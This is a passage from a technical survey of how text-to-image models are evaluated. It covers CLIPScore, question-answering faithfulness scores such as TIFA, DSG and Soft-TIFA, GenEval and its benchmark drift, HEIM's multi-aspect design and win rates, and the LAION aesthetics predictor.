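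Weak attribute binding can hide stereotypes as well. Yuksekgonul and colleagues cite a case in which DALL-E, prompted for a disabled woman leading a meeting, showed an able-bodied leader and a disabled person in the audience. The picture contains everything the prompt mentions, so CLIPScore would probably rate it highly.

### Current use

CLIPScore was still used in 2025 and 2026, most visibly in image captioning, its original field. *Vision-Based Natural Language Scene Understanding for Autonomous Driving* (2026) includes it among the metrics for descriptions of traffic scenes, and *A Conformal Risk Control Framework for Granular Word Assessment and Uncertainty Calibration* (2025) bases uncertainty estimates on it. Its standing in image generation is harder to judge. Chen and colleagues write that many influential image and video methods still report it, but all their examples date from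 2022 and 2023. In their paper and in Elfatairy and colleagues' paper, it is a baseline that newer metrics easily outperform.

The best argument for keeping CLIPScore is that it needs little compute. Hessel and colleagues scored about 4,000 image-text pairs a minute on a single consumer graphics card, so 30,000 images would take under eight minutes. One of the best judges in Elfatairy and colleagues' comparison, a vision-language model with 32 billion parameters, needed about a second per image and 63 gigabytes of graphics memory. At that rate, the same 30,000 images would take about eight hours, though they ran the model one image at a time, and batching would narrow the gap. CLIPScore also needs no reference images or generated questions, and it gives the same result every time for a fixed encoder.

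CLIPScore is useful for catching gross failures during development. If a code change disconnects the prompt from the generator, FID may hardly change, but CLIPScore will drop sharply and the team will know within minutes. A small rise, such as from 0.75 to 0.76, could come from a style that CLIP scores higher, so it isn't a reason to pick one model over another without asking people or using a more detailed metric.

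## Faithfulness scores based on question answering

CLIPScore gives one number for the whole prompt, so it can't show that an image has the right animals but the wrong number of them. TIFA (Text-to-Image Faithfulness evaluation with question Answering) breaks the prompt into questions and has a model answer them from the image. Later scores in the same family use a single question or an object detector instead.

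### How TIFA works

Hu and colleagues combined three models.

1. A language model, originally GPT-3, lists the elements of the prompt (nouns, verbs, adjectives and short phrases) and writes two questions with answer choices for each. One is a question to which a faithful image gives the answer "yes", and the other has the element itself as its answer.
2. UnifiedQA, a text-only model, answers the questions from the prompt alone. If its answers don't match GPT-3's, the program drops the question. People who reviewed 1,000 of the surviving questions found only 7 unreasonable.
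3. A VQA model answers the remaining questions from the image.

The score is the share of answers that match:

$$\text{TIFA} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}\left[A_i^{\text{VQA}} = A_i\right]$$

Here $N$ is the number of questions, $A_i$ is the expected answer and $A_i^{\text{VQA}}$ is the VQA model's answer. The bracket equals 1 if the two answers match and 0 otherwise.

Suppose a generator draws only two dogs for the prompt "A photo of three dogs", whose elements are "photo", "three" and "dogs". The questions about "three" below come from Hu and colleagues, and the other four are examples that follow the same pattern.

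| Element | Question | Expected | From the image |
|---|---|---|---|
| photo | Is this a photo? | yes | yes |
| photo | What kind of picture is this? | photo | photo |
| three | Are there three dogs? | yes | **no** |
| three | How many dogs are there? | 3 | **2** |
| dogs | Are there dogs? | yes | yes |
| dogs | What animal is in the picture? | dog | dog |

Four of the six answers match, so the image scores 4/6, or 0.67. The penalty depends on the length of the prompt. In a prompt with twelve elements, the same counting error would lower the score by a twelfth instead of a third.

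Unlike CLIPScore, TIFA shows which kinds of content a model gets wrong. Hu and colleagues published a benchmark of 4,081 prompts with 25,829 ready-made questions, sorted into categories such as colour, counting and location. Stable Diffusion did well on animals, colours and materials but poorly on shapes, counts and spatial relations. Scores also fell quickly once a prompt named more than five objects, people or animals.

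### Agreement with human ratings

To validate TIFA, Hu and colleagues had people rate 800 images from 1 to 5. Five generators had made the images from 160 prompts. TIFA's scores had a Spearman correlation (like Kendall's, a measure of how well two rankings agree) of 0.60 with the ratings, compared with 0.33 for CLIPScore. The rating instructions may have helped TIFA, because Hu and colleagues asked raters to count how many elements of the prompt were missing or wrong, which is close to what TIFA counts.

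The size of TIFA's lead over CLIPScore also depends on the raters. *Davidsonian Scene Graph* (Cho, Hu and colleagues, 2023) collected new ratings for the same prompts and five generators. TIFA's correlation with these ratings was 0.35, and CLIPScore's was 0.28. With two other VQA models, TIFA reached 0.43 and 0.46.

Hu and colleagues also checked the VQA models by having people answer 1,029 of the questions. The best model, mPLUG, gave the same answer as the people 84.5% of the time, and the weakest of the five 76.1%. When they checked the questions on which images had lost points with mPLUG, the VQA model was wrong in under a quarter of cases, and the image was wrong in the rest. This second check didn't cover points that a VQA model awards by mistake, which turned out to be a serious problem.

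### Davidsonian Scene Graph: questions that depend on each other

If the generator draws three cats when the prompt asks for three dogs, the question "How many dogs are there?" has no correct answer among TIFA's choices, which run from 1 to 4. A VQA model that picks 3 gives the image a point for dogs that aren't there. Cho and colleagues found many such contradictions, including a VQA model that answered "no" when asked whether there was a car and "yes" when asked whether the car was playing soccer.

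Their remedy, Davidsonian Scene Graph (DSG), arranges the questions in a graph. For example, "Is the motorcycle blue?" depends on "Is there a motorcycle?", and if the answer to the parent question is "no", the dependent question counts as "no" too. DSG also limits each question to one fact and avoids duplicates. On 30 prompts that experts checked by hand, 97.5% of DSG's questions were unique, compared with 65.4% of TIFA's.

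With PaLI as the VQA model, the dependencies barely changed the correlation with overall ratings, which was 0.571 with them and 0.570 without. But they raised the share of individual questions on which PaLI's answers matched people's from 65.2% to 73.8%. The graph is therefore most useful to a developer who reads the separate answers to find out what went wrong.

The VQA model, PaLI, still scored images more generously than people did. Its answers gave Stable Diffusion 2.1 a score of 80.5%, while people's answers to the same questions gave it 59.1%. On prompts written by real users, the gap was wider, at 89.7% against 46.9%. Some of those questions have no clear answer ("is the art elegant?"), and people disagreed about them too. But PaLI also did poorly on questions with clear answers. On questions about written text, it matched people only 13.7% of the time, because it nearly always answered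 "yes" if the image contained any text.

PaLI still ranked Stable Diffusion last of the three generators overall, as people did. On the counting prompts, it ranked the three in the reverse order from people, though the scores were close.

### VQAScore: the probability of "yes"

A prompt can lose some of its meaning when it is split into parts. In *Evaluating Text-to-Visual Generation with Image-to-Text Generation*, Lin, Pathak and colleagues (2024) gave DSG a prompt in which one person talks on the phone happily while another sits angrily. DSG's questions included "is the someone happy?" and "is there another person?". The answer to both would still be "yes" if the two people's moods were swapped.

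Their own metric, VQAScore, keeps the prompt whole. It puts the text $t$ into a single question about the image $i$ and takes the probability that the VQA model assigns to the answer "Yes":

$$\text{VQAScore}(i,t) = P(\text{"Yes"} \mid i,\ \text{"Does this figure show '}t\text{'? Please answer yes or no."})$$

TIFA would treat probabilities of 0.55 and 0.95 as the same "yes", whereas VQAScore keeps the difference. This also makes VQAScore less sensitive to a VQA model's bias towards "yes". On DSG's questions for one difficult test, the model LLaVA-1.5 leaned towards "yes" on 80% of the questions whose right answer was "no". But its probability of "yes" can be lower for a bad image than for a good one, so VQAScore may still rank the two correctly.

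That test was Winoground, in which each item has two images and two easily confused captions. A metric passes an item only if it matches images to captions correctly in both directions. Lin and colleagues ran all the methods on the same VQA model, CLIP-FlanT5, which they had trained themselves. VQAScore passed 46.0% of the items, TIFA 16.0% and DSG 9.8%. Guessing would pass 16.7%, and people pass 85.5%. With LLaVA-1.5, VQAScore's result fell to 29.8%, still about twice that of the other two. (CLIP-FlanT5 uses CLIP's image encoder, so this metric isn't fully independent of CLIP either.)

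However, VQAScore, like CLIPScore, doesn't show why a score is low. *DEPICT* (2026) tries to keep both advantages by combining a VQAScore term with a set of yes/no questions. The same model answers each question twice, once from the image and once from the prompt, and the score is higher when the answers agree.

### GenEval: object detectors

*GenEval* (Ghosh, Hajishirzi and Schmidt, 2023) replaces the questions with an object detector, a network that finds and labels the objects in an image. Its 553 prompts are built from fixed templates and cover six tasks: one object, two objects, counting, colour, relative position, and two objects with different colours.

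The prompt "A photo of three dogs" fits the counting template. If the detector finds only two dogs, the image scores 0, whereas TIFA would give it 0.67. To check a colour, the program crops the object, paints the background grey and has CLIP choose the best-fitting colour name. To check a position, it compares the centres of the two objects' bounding boxes.

GenEval agreed with human annotators on 83% of images when it came out, close to the 88% agreement between the annotators themselves. CLIPScore reached 80%, but only after Ghosh and colleagues had tuned its threshold separately for each task. GenEval's lead was largest on counting, at 22 percentage points. The method had known weaknesses, including overlapping objects, objects with holes and clip art, but these mattered little for the images generated at the time.

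### Benchmark drift

GenEval's detector stayed the same while the generators changed. In *GenEval 2*, Kamath, Chang and colleagues (2025) call the result benchmark drift, meaning that a benchmark's fixed judge agrees less with people as the models it scores change. They measured it by running eight generators on GenEval's prompts and asking three people about each image. The table gives the percentage of images judged correct for six of the models.

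| Model | GenEval | People |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 44.8 | 42.5 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 53.5 | 56.6 |
| FLUX.1-dev | 62.9 | 73.1 |
| Bagel | 78.8 | 87.7 |
| Qwen-Image | 81.4 | 92.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 75.4 | 93.1 |

GenEval was within about three points of the human score for the two oldest models, but 17.7 points too low for Gemini 2.5 Flash Image. That error is much larger than the gains of two or three points that papers often report on this benchmark. The errors also changed the ranking, putting Gemini below both Bagel and Qwen-Image, while people placed it first.

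The detector was trained on COCO photographs, in which a dining table usually appears from above with chairs or people around it. When Bagel generated a dining table that didn't look like this, GenEval failed to detect it. Choosing models by GenEval would therefore favour those whose pictures resemble COCO, much as choosing by FID favours those whose pictures resemble its reference set.

Mun, Cho and Ok (2026) came across the same problem when testing *EPIC*, a program that checks a generated image against each requirement in the prompt, then edits or redraws it if something is missing. GenEval failed 227 of EPIC's images. Mun and colleagues rechecked them with GPT-5.5, which judged 190 (83.7%) to be correct. These included all 19 failures on the one-object and two-object tasks.

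The audit is narrower than the human study. A model judged only those images from one system that GenEval had marked incorrect, so 83.7% isn't GenEval's overall error rate. But if the audit is right and all the images GenEval passed were correct, EPIC's true score would be about 98% instead of the reported 90%. Kamath and colleagues also found little room for higher scores. When they added detail to the prompts before generation, as many current systems do, people judged at least 94.8% of the images correct for each of FLUX.1-dev, Bagel, Qwen-Image and Gemini 2.5 Flash Image.

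### GenEval 2 and Soft-TIFA

GenEval 2 uses harder prompts and a different judge. Each of its 800 prompts contains three to ten "atoms", which are objects, attributes, counts or relations. One ten-atom prompt describes seven purple flamingos playing with a green sheep behind five metal croissants. Half of its 40 objects come from outside COCO. In the human evaluation, the best model got 85.3% of the atoms right but only 35.8% of the complete prompts.

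The new judge, Soft-TIFA, asks one question per atom and records the probability $p_i$ that the VQA model gives to the correct answer. It then averages the probabilities in two ways:

$$\text{AM} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} p_i \qquad\qquad \text{GM} = \left(\prod_{i=1}^{N} p_i\right)^{1/N}$$

The arithmetic mean (AM) estimates how many of the prompt's atoms the image matches, and the geometric mean (GM) estimates how likely the image is to match the whole prompt. Suppose the prompt is "three brown dogs", the image shows two brown dogs, and the probabilities are 0.95 for "dogs", 0.95 for "brown" and 0.10 for "three". The AM is 0.67, but the GM is only 0.45, because one very low factor greatly reduces the product.

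Kamath and colleagues compared the scores by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct image scores higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one. With the same VQA model, Soft-TIFA's geometric mean reached 94.5%, VQAScore 92.4% and TIFA 91.6%. The absolute values of Soft-TIFA's geometric mean are less reliable than its rankings. For example, it gave Gemini 44.6% on complete prompts, while people gave 31.0%.

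This result seems to contradict Lin and colleagues, who found that splitting the prompt into separate questions worked less well than asking about the whole prompt. The prompts probably explain most of the difference. GenEval 2 builds its prompts from templates, so a program can write one clear question for every part. Winoground's sentences are more complex, and a language model has to work out how to divide them. Soft-TIFA also uses probabilities, which Lin and colleagues had found important. The case for splitting free-form prompts is therefore weaker than the GenEval 2 figures suggest.

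VQA-based metrics also drift from human judgment as generators change. Kamath and colleagues tested three generations of the Qwen VQA model, released between August 2024 and September 2025. With each one, VQAScore agreed well with people about generators older than the VQA model and progressively less well about newer ones. Soft-TIFA declined less, possibly because a simple question about one object is easier to answer when the style of picture is unfamiliar, but Kamath and colleagues warn that it may still drift over a longer period. A developer can replace the VQA model, but would then have to rescore the old images to compare them with new ones.

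EPIC has already raised the geometric mean of the generator FLUX.2-Klein-9B on GenEval 2 from 34.2% to 71.5%. However, EPIC checks much the same requirements as Soft-TIFA, and its benefit was hard to see on more varied prompts. On the 200 prompts of DrawBench, it raised VQAScore from 0.856 to 0.896. Volunteers preferred its images to the generator's unedited ones for prompt alignment 54.1% of the time (counting ties as half), which was not statistically significant.

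### Negation

TIFA's yes/no questions are written so that the correct answer is "yes" if the image is faithful. A prompt such as "a non-wooden bench" therefore leads to questions like "Is the bench non-wooden?", which VQA models answer badly.

Elfatairy and colleagues tested eight VQA models on their 600 human-labelled images. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 100 is perfect. On plain questions ("Is the bench wooden?", with "no" as the right answer), Qwen3-VL-32B reached 74.3, higher than the 65.6 for one annotator compared with the majority of the other two. mPLUG, which Hu and colleagues recommended for TIFA, reached only 16.0. On negated questions, all eight models agreed less with people, by 1.3 to 18.8 points.

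The plain form needs a separate question about whether there is a bench, as in DSG, because an image with no bench would also get the right answer, "no". Splitting the prompt into separate questions helped every model here. Qwen3-VL-32B's agreement was only 48.2 when it judged the whole prompt in one question.

Up-to-date detectors can also do well. Elfatairy and colleagues built a judge from recent detection, segmentation and depth models, and it reached 72.0 with a small fraction of the parameters of Qwen3-VL-32B. They tuned its thresholds on 140 of the same 600 images, which may inflate the score slightly.

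They then used this judge to score 211,200 images from eleven generators. Nine did worse on prompts with one negated statement than on prompts with one positive statement. For colours, average accuracy fell from 85.0% to 31.3%. In 41.5% of all failed statements, the image showed exactly what the prompt had ruled out. The ranking also changed, with FLUX.2-dev best on a single positive statement and Janus-Pro-7B best on a single negated one. GenEval's templates contain no negation, so a team that relied on it would not see this difference.

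### What the prompt leaves open

For the prompt "a photo of a doctor", a question-based score is based on whether the image is a photo and whether it shows a doctor. Suppose a generator produces 100 such photos and every doctor is a white man. All the images pass, so the generator gets the same perfect score as one whose doctors vary in sex, age and skin colour. A team choosing between the two on faithfulness alone would have no reason to prefer either.

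These metrics ignore, by design, anything the prompt doesn't mention. Cho and colleagues require the questions to cover everything in the prompt and nothing else. GenEval checks only the elements that the prompt specifies. TIFA's text-only filter is meant to remove questions that can't be answered from the prompt, which should include "Is the doctor a man?" if the prompt doesn't give the doctor's gender. For the same reason, the metrics don't check for a sixth finger, a watermark or an unwanted stranger in the background.

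The rule makes sense for a single image, because if the user didn't ask for a man or a woman, neither is a mistake. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that VQAScore doesn't measure toxicity or bias, and suggest that fine-tuning on relevant data could change this. That is plausible for toxicity, which can appear in a single picture. But a tendency to draw doctors as men is visible only across many pictures, so an evaluator would have to check the doctor's sex in the whole set and decide what share of women to compare the result with.

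*DEPICT* has a model answer questions from the prompt and instructs it to describe what a correct image should show, including details the prompt only implies. This could catch a missing detail that any reader would expect, but it could also penalize images that contradict the model's assumptions. For example, if one of the questions were about a nurse's sex, a model that assumed nurses are women would mark a picture of a male nurse as less faithful.

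## The design and results of the HEIM benchmark

Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models released HEIM in 2023 to evaluate text-to-image models on 12 aspects, including several that FID, CLIPScore and the question-based scores leave out. Lee and colleagues found that earlier evaluations of the models they planned to compare had no results for six of these aspects and covered 11% of the possible model-aspect pairs.

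### Aspects, scenarios, adaptation and metrics

Each test in HEIM has four components. The aspect is the quality to be judged. The scenario is a set of prompts that represents one use of a model. The adaptation is the procedure for running the model on those prompts, and the metric turns the resulting images into a number. This structure was inspired by HELM, Stanford's earlier benchmark for language models.

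In HEIM, a model is fair if it performs equally well for different social groups. For one scenario, Lee and colleagues replaced words for men with words for women in COCO captions, so that a man on a fancy motorcycle became a woman on a fancy motorcycle. They gave each model the new captions without examples or extra instructions, then used human ratings and CLIPScore to measure how much alignment changed compared with the original captions.

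HEIM includes more scenarios made from the same captions by adding typos, an art style or words from African American English, and by translating them into Chinese, Hindi and Spanish. In total, it has 62 scenarios, 25 metrics and 26 models, with about 500,000 prompts. The scenarios differ greatly in size. COCO supplies 40,504 captions, while the scenario on stereotypes about mental disorders has nine prompts.

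| Aspect | Question | Main metrics |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment | Does the image match the prompt? | Human rating, CLIPScore |
| Quality | Does it look like a real photograph? | Human rating, FID, Inception Score |
| Aesthetics | Is it pleasing to look at? | Human ratings, LAION aesthetic predictor, fractal coefficient |
| Originality | Is it novel, and does it avoid copyright infringement? | Human rating, watermark detector |
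| Reasoning | Are objects, counts and positions right? | Human alignment rating, CLIPScore, object detector |
| Knowledge | Does the model know real people and places? | Human alignment rating, CLIPScore |
| Bias | Is the demographic mix skewed? | Balance of gender and skin tone over eight images |
| Toxicity | Is the image violent, sexual or otherwise inappropriate? | Share of images that classifiers or filters flag |
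| Fairness | Does performance differ between social groups? | Change in alignment with altered gender words or dialect |
| Robustness | Do typos matter? | Change in alignment with typos |
| Multilinguality | Do other languages work? | Change in alignment after translation |
| Efficiency | How fast is the model? | Seconds per image |

Eight of these aspects have at least one automatic metric that relies on CLIP. CLIPScore is used for alignment, reasoning, knowledge, fairness, robustness and multilinguality. The LAION predictor uses CLIP embeddings, and a CLIP classifier labels the gender of people in the images.

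Adaptation can change the results a great deal. Lee and colleagues ran every model with its default settings, so the scores reflect both the model and the guidance scale its developers chose. They also tested Stable Diffusion 1.4 with and without Promptist, a language model that rewrites the user's prompt before the generator receives it. Promptist's developers had trained it with a reward for attractive images that kept the user's intention. With Promptist, the same image generator beat 88% of the other models on aesthetics, up from 67%, but the share it beat on photographic quality fell from 88% to 4%.

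### Human ratings and automatic scores

For the human metrics, Lee and colleagues hired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a crowdsourcing site. At least five of them rated each image, with at least 100 images for each aspect. They answered multiple-choice questions about alignment, photorealism, aesthetics, originality and whether the subject of the image was clear. To test photorealism, Lee and colleagues mixed 100 generated images with 100 real photographs.

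Workers earned $0.02 per answer, based on a wage of $16 an hour. That allows 4.5 seconds per answer, which may be enough to notice that a dog is missing from an image but is very little time to judge whether a logo is original. At this rate, the total cost of $13,433.55 would pay for at most about 670,000 answers.

Lee and colleagues compared the human ratings with the automatic scores. The correlation was 0.42 for alignment (CLIPScore), 0.59 for quality (FID) and 0.39 for aesthetics (the LAION predictor). They called the agreement weak overall and recommended human ratings for future research.

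These three figures are less precise than they look. FID can only be calculated for a set of images, so its correlation must come from comparing models, of which there were at most 26. If the other two correlations were calculated in the same way, a standard 95% interval would run from about 0.04 to 0.70 for the 0.42, and from about 0.26 to 0.80 for the 0.59. HEIM's results therefore give good reason to distrust all three scores as substitutes for human ratings, but they don't establish that FID is the best of them. The test may also have been easier for FID, because its reference images and the question put to the raters both favoured photographs over art.

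### Win rates

HEIM's summary table reports win rates. A model's win rate is the chance that it beats another model drawn at random on a given metric:

$$W_i = \frac{1}{M-1}\sum_{j \neq i}\mathbb{1}\left[\text{model } i \text{ beats model } j\right]$$

Here $M$ is the number of models, and the bracket equals 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. With 26 models, each win adds 1/25, or 0.04. Win rates put measurements with different units, such as seconds and ratings from 1 to 5, on a common scale. The table gives win rates for six of the models. In the bias and toxicity columns, a higher win rate means less bias or toxicity.

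| Model | Alignment | Quality | Aesthetics | Originality | Gender bias | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DALL-E 2 | 0.971 | 1.00 | 0.843 | 0.67 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| Dreamlike Photoreal 2.0 | 0.851 | 0.96 | 0.843 | 0.80 | 0.46 | 0.44 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 0.691 | 0.88 | 0.667 | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.00 |
| Openjourney v1 | 0.617 | 0.08 | 0.837 | 0.86 | 0.26 | 0.28 |
| GigaGAN | 0.434 | 0.48 | 0.167 | 0.24 | 0.32 | 0.84 |
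| minDALL-E | 0.154 | 0.32 | 0.483 | 0.76 | 1.00 | 0.96 |

No model led on every aspect. DALL-E 2 ranked first on alignment, quality and reasoning, but beat only a tenth of the other models on gender bias. minDALL-E, a small model trained on 14 million image-text pairs, was the least biased by gender and among the least toxic, but ranked near the bottom on alignment. Openjourney, which its developers had fine-tuned on Midjourney images, did well on aesthetics and originality, but its images looked little like photographs.

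These models are all old now, and their scores are of historical interest. The more durable finding is that the models that led on faithfulness and realism didn't necessarily lead on the ethical aspects. The survey *Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models* (2026) also reports that studies commonly find trade-offs between fidelity and fairness.

Some of minDALL-E's advantage may come from poor drawing. HEIM's gender score depends on CLIP classifying each picture as male or female. If the faces are unclear, CLIP's labels will be closer to random, and so closer to the even split that HEIM counts as unbiased. Lee and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

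Win rates also don't measure the size of a difference. DALL-E 2 had a quality win rate of 1.00 because it beat all 25 other models, but no model averaged more than 3 out of 5 for photorealism, while real COCO photographs averaged 4.48. A trivial difference can also move a model down a full place in the ranking. If ratings vary between images with a standard deviation of 1 point, an average over 100 images has a standard error of 0.1, so two models whose averages differ by 0.1 could easily swap places in a second test.

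The underlying measurements are often more informative than the win rates. On reasoning, DALL-E 2's win rate was 0.993, but the object detector judged only 47.2% of its images correct. Its alignment rating was 4.44 on English captions and fell by 0.16 in Spanish, 0.54 in Chinese and 2.64 in Hindi, making it nearly unusable in Hindi. Changes of wording within English mattered less. Typos lowered alignment for about half the models, by at most 0.2 points, and African American English lowered Openjourney's by 0.25 points. Several models, including Stable Diffusion and Openjourney, produced inappropriate images for more than 10% of the non-toxic prompts chosen to provoke them, while minDALL-E and GigaGAN did so for less than 1%.

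### The pool of models

A model's win rate depends on which other models are in the comparison. Of the 26 entries in HEIM, 17 are versions of Stable Diffusion, models built on it, or, in one case, a search engine for images it generated. A model that avoids Stable Diffusion's usual faults can therefore win many of its comparisons for the same reason.

The toxicity column ranks every model, so the win rates can be recalculated without those 17 entries. DALL-E 2 would beat four of its eight remaining rivals, and its win rate would fall from 0.80 to 0.50, even though its images would be the same. minDALL-E would beat seven of its eight, and its win rate would fall only from 0.96 to 0.88. The gap between the two models would more than double, from 0.16 to 0.38, so toxicity would separate them more in any average over several aspects, even if its weight stayed the same.

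Win rates are a poor measure of progress over time because a model's win rate can fall when stronger models are added to the comparison, or rise when someone adds several weak variants of an old model. A developer who wants to know whether a new version is less toxic than the last one needs to compare the share of toxic images each version produces.

### Weights

HEIM doesn't combine its aspects into one overall score, but a team that has to release a single model must weigh them somehow. Suppose it is choosing between DALL-E 2 and minDALL-E on alignment, quality, gender bias and toxicity. With equal weights, DALL-E 2 wins:

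$$\text{DALL-E 2: } \frac{0.971 + 1.00 + 0.10 + 0.80}{4} = 0.72 \qquad \text{minDALL-E: } \frac{0.154 + 0.32 + 1.00 + 0.96}{4} = 0.61$$

If gender bias and toxicity count double, minDALL-E wins:

$$\text{DALL-E 2: } \frac{0.971 + 1.00 + 2(0.10 + 0.80)}{6} = 0.63 \qquad \text{minDALL-E: } \frac{0.154 + 0.32 + 2(1.00 + 0.96)}{6} = 0.73$$

The order changes once the last two aspects have about 1.4 times the weight of the first two. Any choice of weights, including equal ones, is a value judgement that measurement cannot settle. An illustrator who checks every picture may care mostly about alignment and quality, while a school that gives the model to children may care much more about toxicity.

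The choice of bias measure matters as much as its weight, and can reverse the conclusion even when bias is weighted generously. HEIM also has a win rate for skin-tone bias, on which DALL-E 2 scored 0.76 and minDALL-E 0.86. If skin tone replaces gender in the calculation, DALL-E 2 wins by 0.88 to 0.57 with equal weights and by 0.85 to 0.69 with double weights.

Later benchmarks often do produce a single total. *OneIG-Bench* (2025) scores alignment, text rendering, reasoning, style and diversity, and *Nucleus-Image* (2026), a report on a new image model, uses the unweighted mean of the five as the final score. By that measure, Qwen-Image (0.539) scores slightly higher than GPT Image 1 (0.533). Doubling the weight of reasoning would put GPT Image 1 ahead, by 0.502 to 0.500.

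Averaging the five scores doesn't give them equal influence. Among the models in *OneIG-Bench*, text rendering scores range from 0.001 to 0.865, while style scores range only from 0.276 to 0.462. Text rendering therefore affects the final ranking far more than style does, and a team that chose models by their average score would be selecting largely for legible text.

An alternative is to keep the scores separate. *DynT2I-Eval* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses automatic judges to rank 12 models on alignment, perceptual quality and aesthetics. FLUX.2-klein-9B came first on alignment but ninth on aesthetics. Z-Image-Turbo came first on perceptual quality but last on aesthetics, and FLUX.1-Krea-dev came first on aesthetics but ninth on perceptual quality. A total score would have hidden these differences. Someone still has to make a value judgement to pick a model, but separate rankings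 leave it to the person who knows what the model is for.

### Limitations and upkeep

Lee and colleagues acknowledge that their 12 aspects may not be exhaustive and that some of the metrics are narrow. The bias metrics cover only binary gender and skin tone, and the efficiency metrics measure time, a rough substitute for the energy a model consumes. The researchers draw no strong conclusions from the human ratings of aesthetics and originality alone, because crowdworkers tend to disagree on them and professional artists or legal experts might judge differently.

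Some of the HEIM researchers worked at Adobe and Aleph Alpha, whose models GigaGAN and MultiFusion were among the 26 evaluated. Lee and colleagues say they treated all models equally, and they released the generated images and ratings so that others could check this.

The HEIM software still exists but isn't fully maintained. According to HELM's undated documentation page *HEIM (Text-to-image Model Evaluation)*, users cannot currently reproduce the full leaderboard with the instructions provided. The developers have also disabled the NSFW metric, one of the toxicity measures, so that the rest of the evaluation can run. The original comparison covers models accessible by July 2023. A team could still run parts of HEIM on a newer model, but it would have to pay for new human ratings, and the object detector may make errors on modern images, as GenEval's does.

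### What later broad benchmarks cover

Several benchmarks from 2025 and 2026 carry the word "holistic" or "comprehensive", but most cover fewer kinds of quality than HEIM. *OneIG-Bench* has no score for bias, toxicity or originality. It also excludes prompts with sensitive content, so it can't be used to test how a model responds to them. Its diversity score measures how much the images for one prompt differ from each other, not whether they are demographically balanced, so ten pictures of male doctors in very different rooms could score well.

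Liang, Li and colleagues (2026) describe *WeGenBench*, their benchmark of 4,000 Chinese and English prompts, as holistic. It scores semantic alignment, aesthetic quality and text rendering. Their comparison of its coverage with that of 16 other benchmarks has no column for bias or toxicity and leaves out HEIM. Marjit, Baiju and colleagues (2026) promise holistic evaluation in the title of *DynEval* and score 36 models on prompt alignment and image quality. They mention HEIM's wider range of aspects in their review of earlier work. *OmniGenBench* (2025) spans more than 50 tasks, but its combined score includes only consistency, realism and aesthetics.

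| Benchmark | Main scores | Bias | Toxicity | Originality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HEIM (2023) | 12 aspects | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| *OneIG-Bench* (2025) | Alignment, text, reasoning, style, diversity | No | No | No |
| Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Qwen-Image-Bench* | Quality, aesthetics, alignment, real-world fidelity, creative generation | Yes, per image | Yes, per image | Yes, within "imagination" |
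| Liang and colleagues (2026) | Alignment, aesthetics, text | No | No | No |
| Marjit and colleagues (2026) | Alignment, image quality | No | No | No |

Newer benchmarks improve on HEIM by testing long passages of text inside images, which the models HEIM evaluated could hardly draw, and by using prompts that are often longer and closer to professional use. But when a team uses a benchmark to choose between models, any aspect the benchmark leaves out gets zero weight in that choice.

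Research on bias and toxicity has continued, mostly in dedicated test suites. *Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models* reviews many of them. *Evaluating the Evaluators* tests whether the models used as judges can recognise stereotypes, violence and other harmful content in generated images. Running such tests alongside a general benchmark is up to the developer.

Qwen-Image-Bench, from Alibaba's Qwen team, is the exception among the newer benchmarks in the table. Li and colleagues divide its five main scores into 56 criteria, including social bias, cultural stereotypes, safety and creative originality. They trained a judge model on more than 130,000 images labelled by 80 art-school graduates, which partly addresses a concern raised in the HEIM paper about relying on untrained crowdworkers. The judge model scores each criterion as 0 (fail), 60 (pass) or 100 (excellent).

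On fairness and safety, nearly all 18 models scored about 60, the mark for a plain pass. Li and colleagues attribute this to developers training models to respect human values in increasingly similar ways. Another explanation is that the test can't detect much. The judge examines one image at a time, so it misses any skew that appears only across many images. HEIM's gender metric at least compares eight images for the same prompt. The judge's rankings of models agreed well with those of human experts (a Spearman correlation of 0.92 overall on Chinese prompts), but the experts rated each of the five main categories as a whole, so this agreement doesn't validate the fairness criteria separately.

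Even a clear failure on fairness would have a limited effect on the total score. Fairness is one of three parts of real-world fidelity, which is one of the five main scores, so it makes up a fifteenth of the total on prompts where every part applies. On those prompts, a model that went from always passing on fairness to always failing would lose 60/15, or 4 points. By comparison, GPT Image 2, which came first in all five categories, leads the runner-up by 4.9 points on Chinese prompts.

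## Scores for aesthetics and originality

Aesthetic scores are based on people's opinions, because no reference picture or list of questions can show whether an image is attractive. Some scoring models are trained on ratings of single images, others on choices between images. Originality is partly a matter of fact, since an image either reproduces a training picture or doesn't, but HEIM also measures it largely by opinion.

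### The LAION aesthetics predictor

LAION, the non-profit that compiled LAION-5B, released a free aesthetics predictor in 2022. Schuhmann (2022), in *LAION-Aesthetics*, describes it as a model that predicts how people would answer the question "How much do you like this image on a scale from 1 to 10?" It passes the image through CLIP's image encoder and takes a weighted sum of the resulting features:

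$$\text{score}(x) = w \cdot z(x) + b$$

Here $z(x)$ is the CLIP embedding of image $x$, a list of 768 numbers, and the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ are learned from the ratings. The score does not depend on the prompt. Schuhmann, LAION's founder, also trained non-linear networks. Some of them predicted the ratings slightly better, but Schuhmann chose the linear version because the images it ranked highest looked best.

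A weighted sum of embedding values can't easily capture aesthetic preferences that depend on context. If blurring shifts an image's embedding in roughly the same way each time, it changes the score by roughly the same amount for a misty landscape, where blur may help, and a passport photo, where it doesn't.

The ratings came from three datasets. In *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment*, Taylor, Agnew and colleagues (2026) traced the datasets' origins through code repositories, documentation and an unlisted video.

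| Dataset | Images | Median ratings per image | Raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| AVA | 255,530 photographs | 201 | Members of a photography contest site |
| Simulacra Aesthetic Captions | 146,372 generated images | 1 | 294 AI enthusiasts |
| LAION-Logos | 26,730 images from LAION-5B | 1 | 18 volunteers |

Members of the English-language contest site cast their votes between 2002 and 2012. They judged each photograph within a themed contest, such as one on skyscapes, so a 6 in one contest doesn't mean the same as a 6 in another. AVA's creators found that contests on themes such as fear drew lower scores. The predictor doesn't account for the theme, so it may have learned to give lower scores to gloomy pictures. It also learned from average votes, which hide disagreement. According to AVA's creators, the photographs that divided voters tended to be unconventional.

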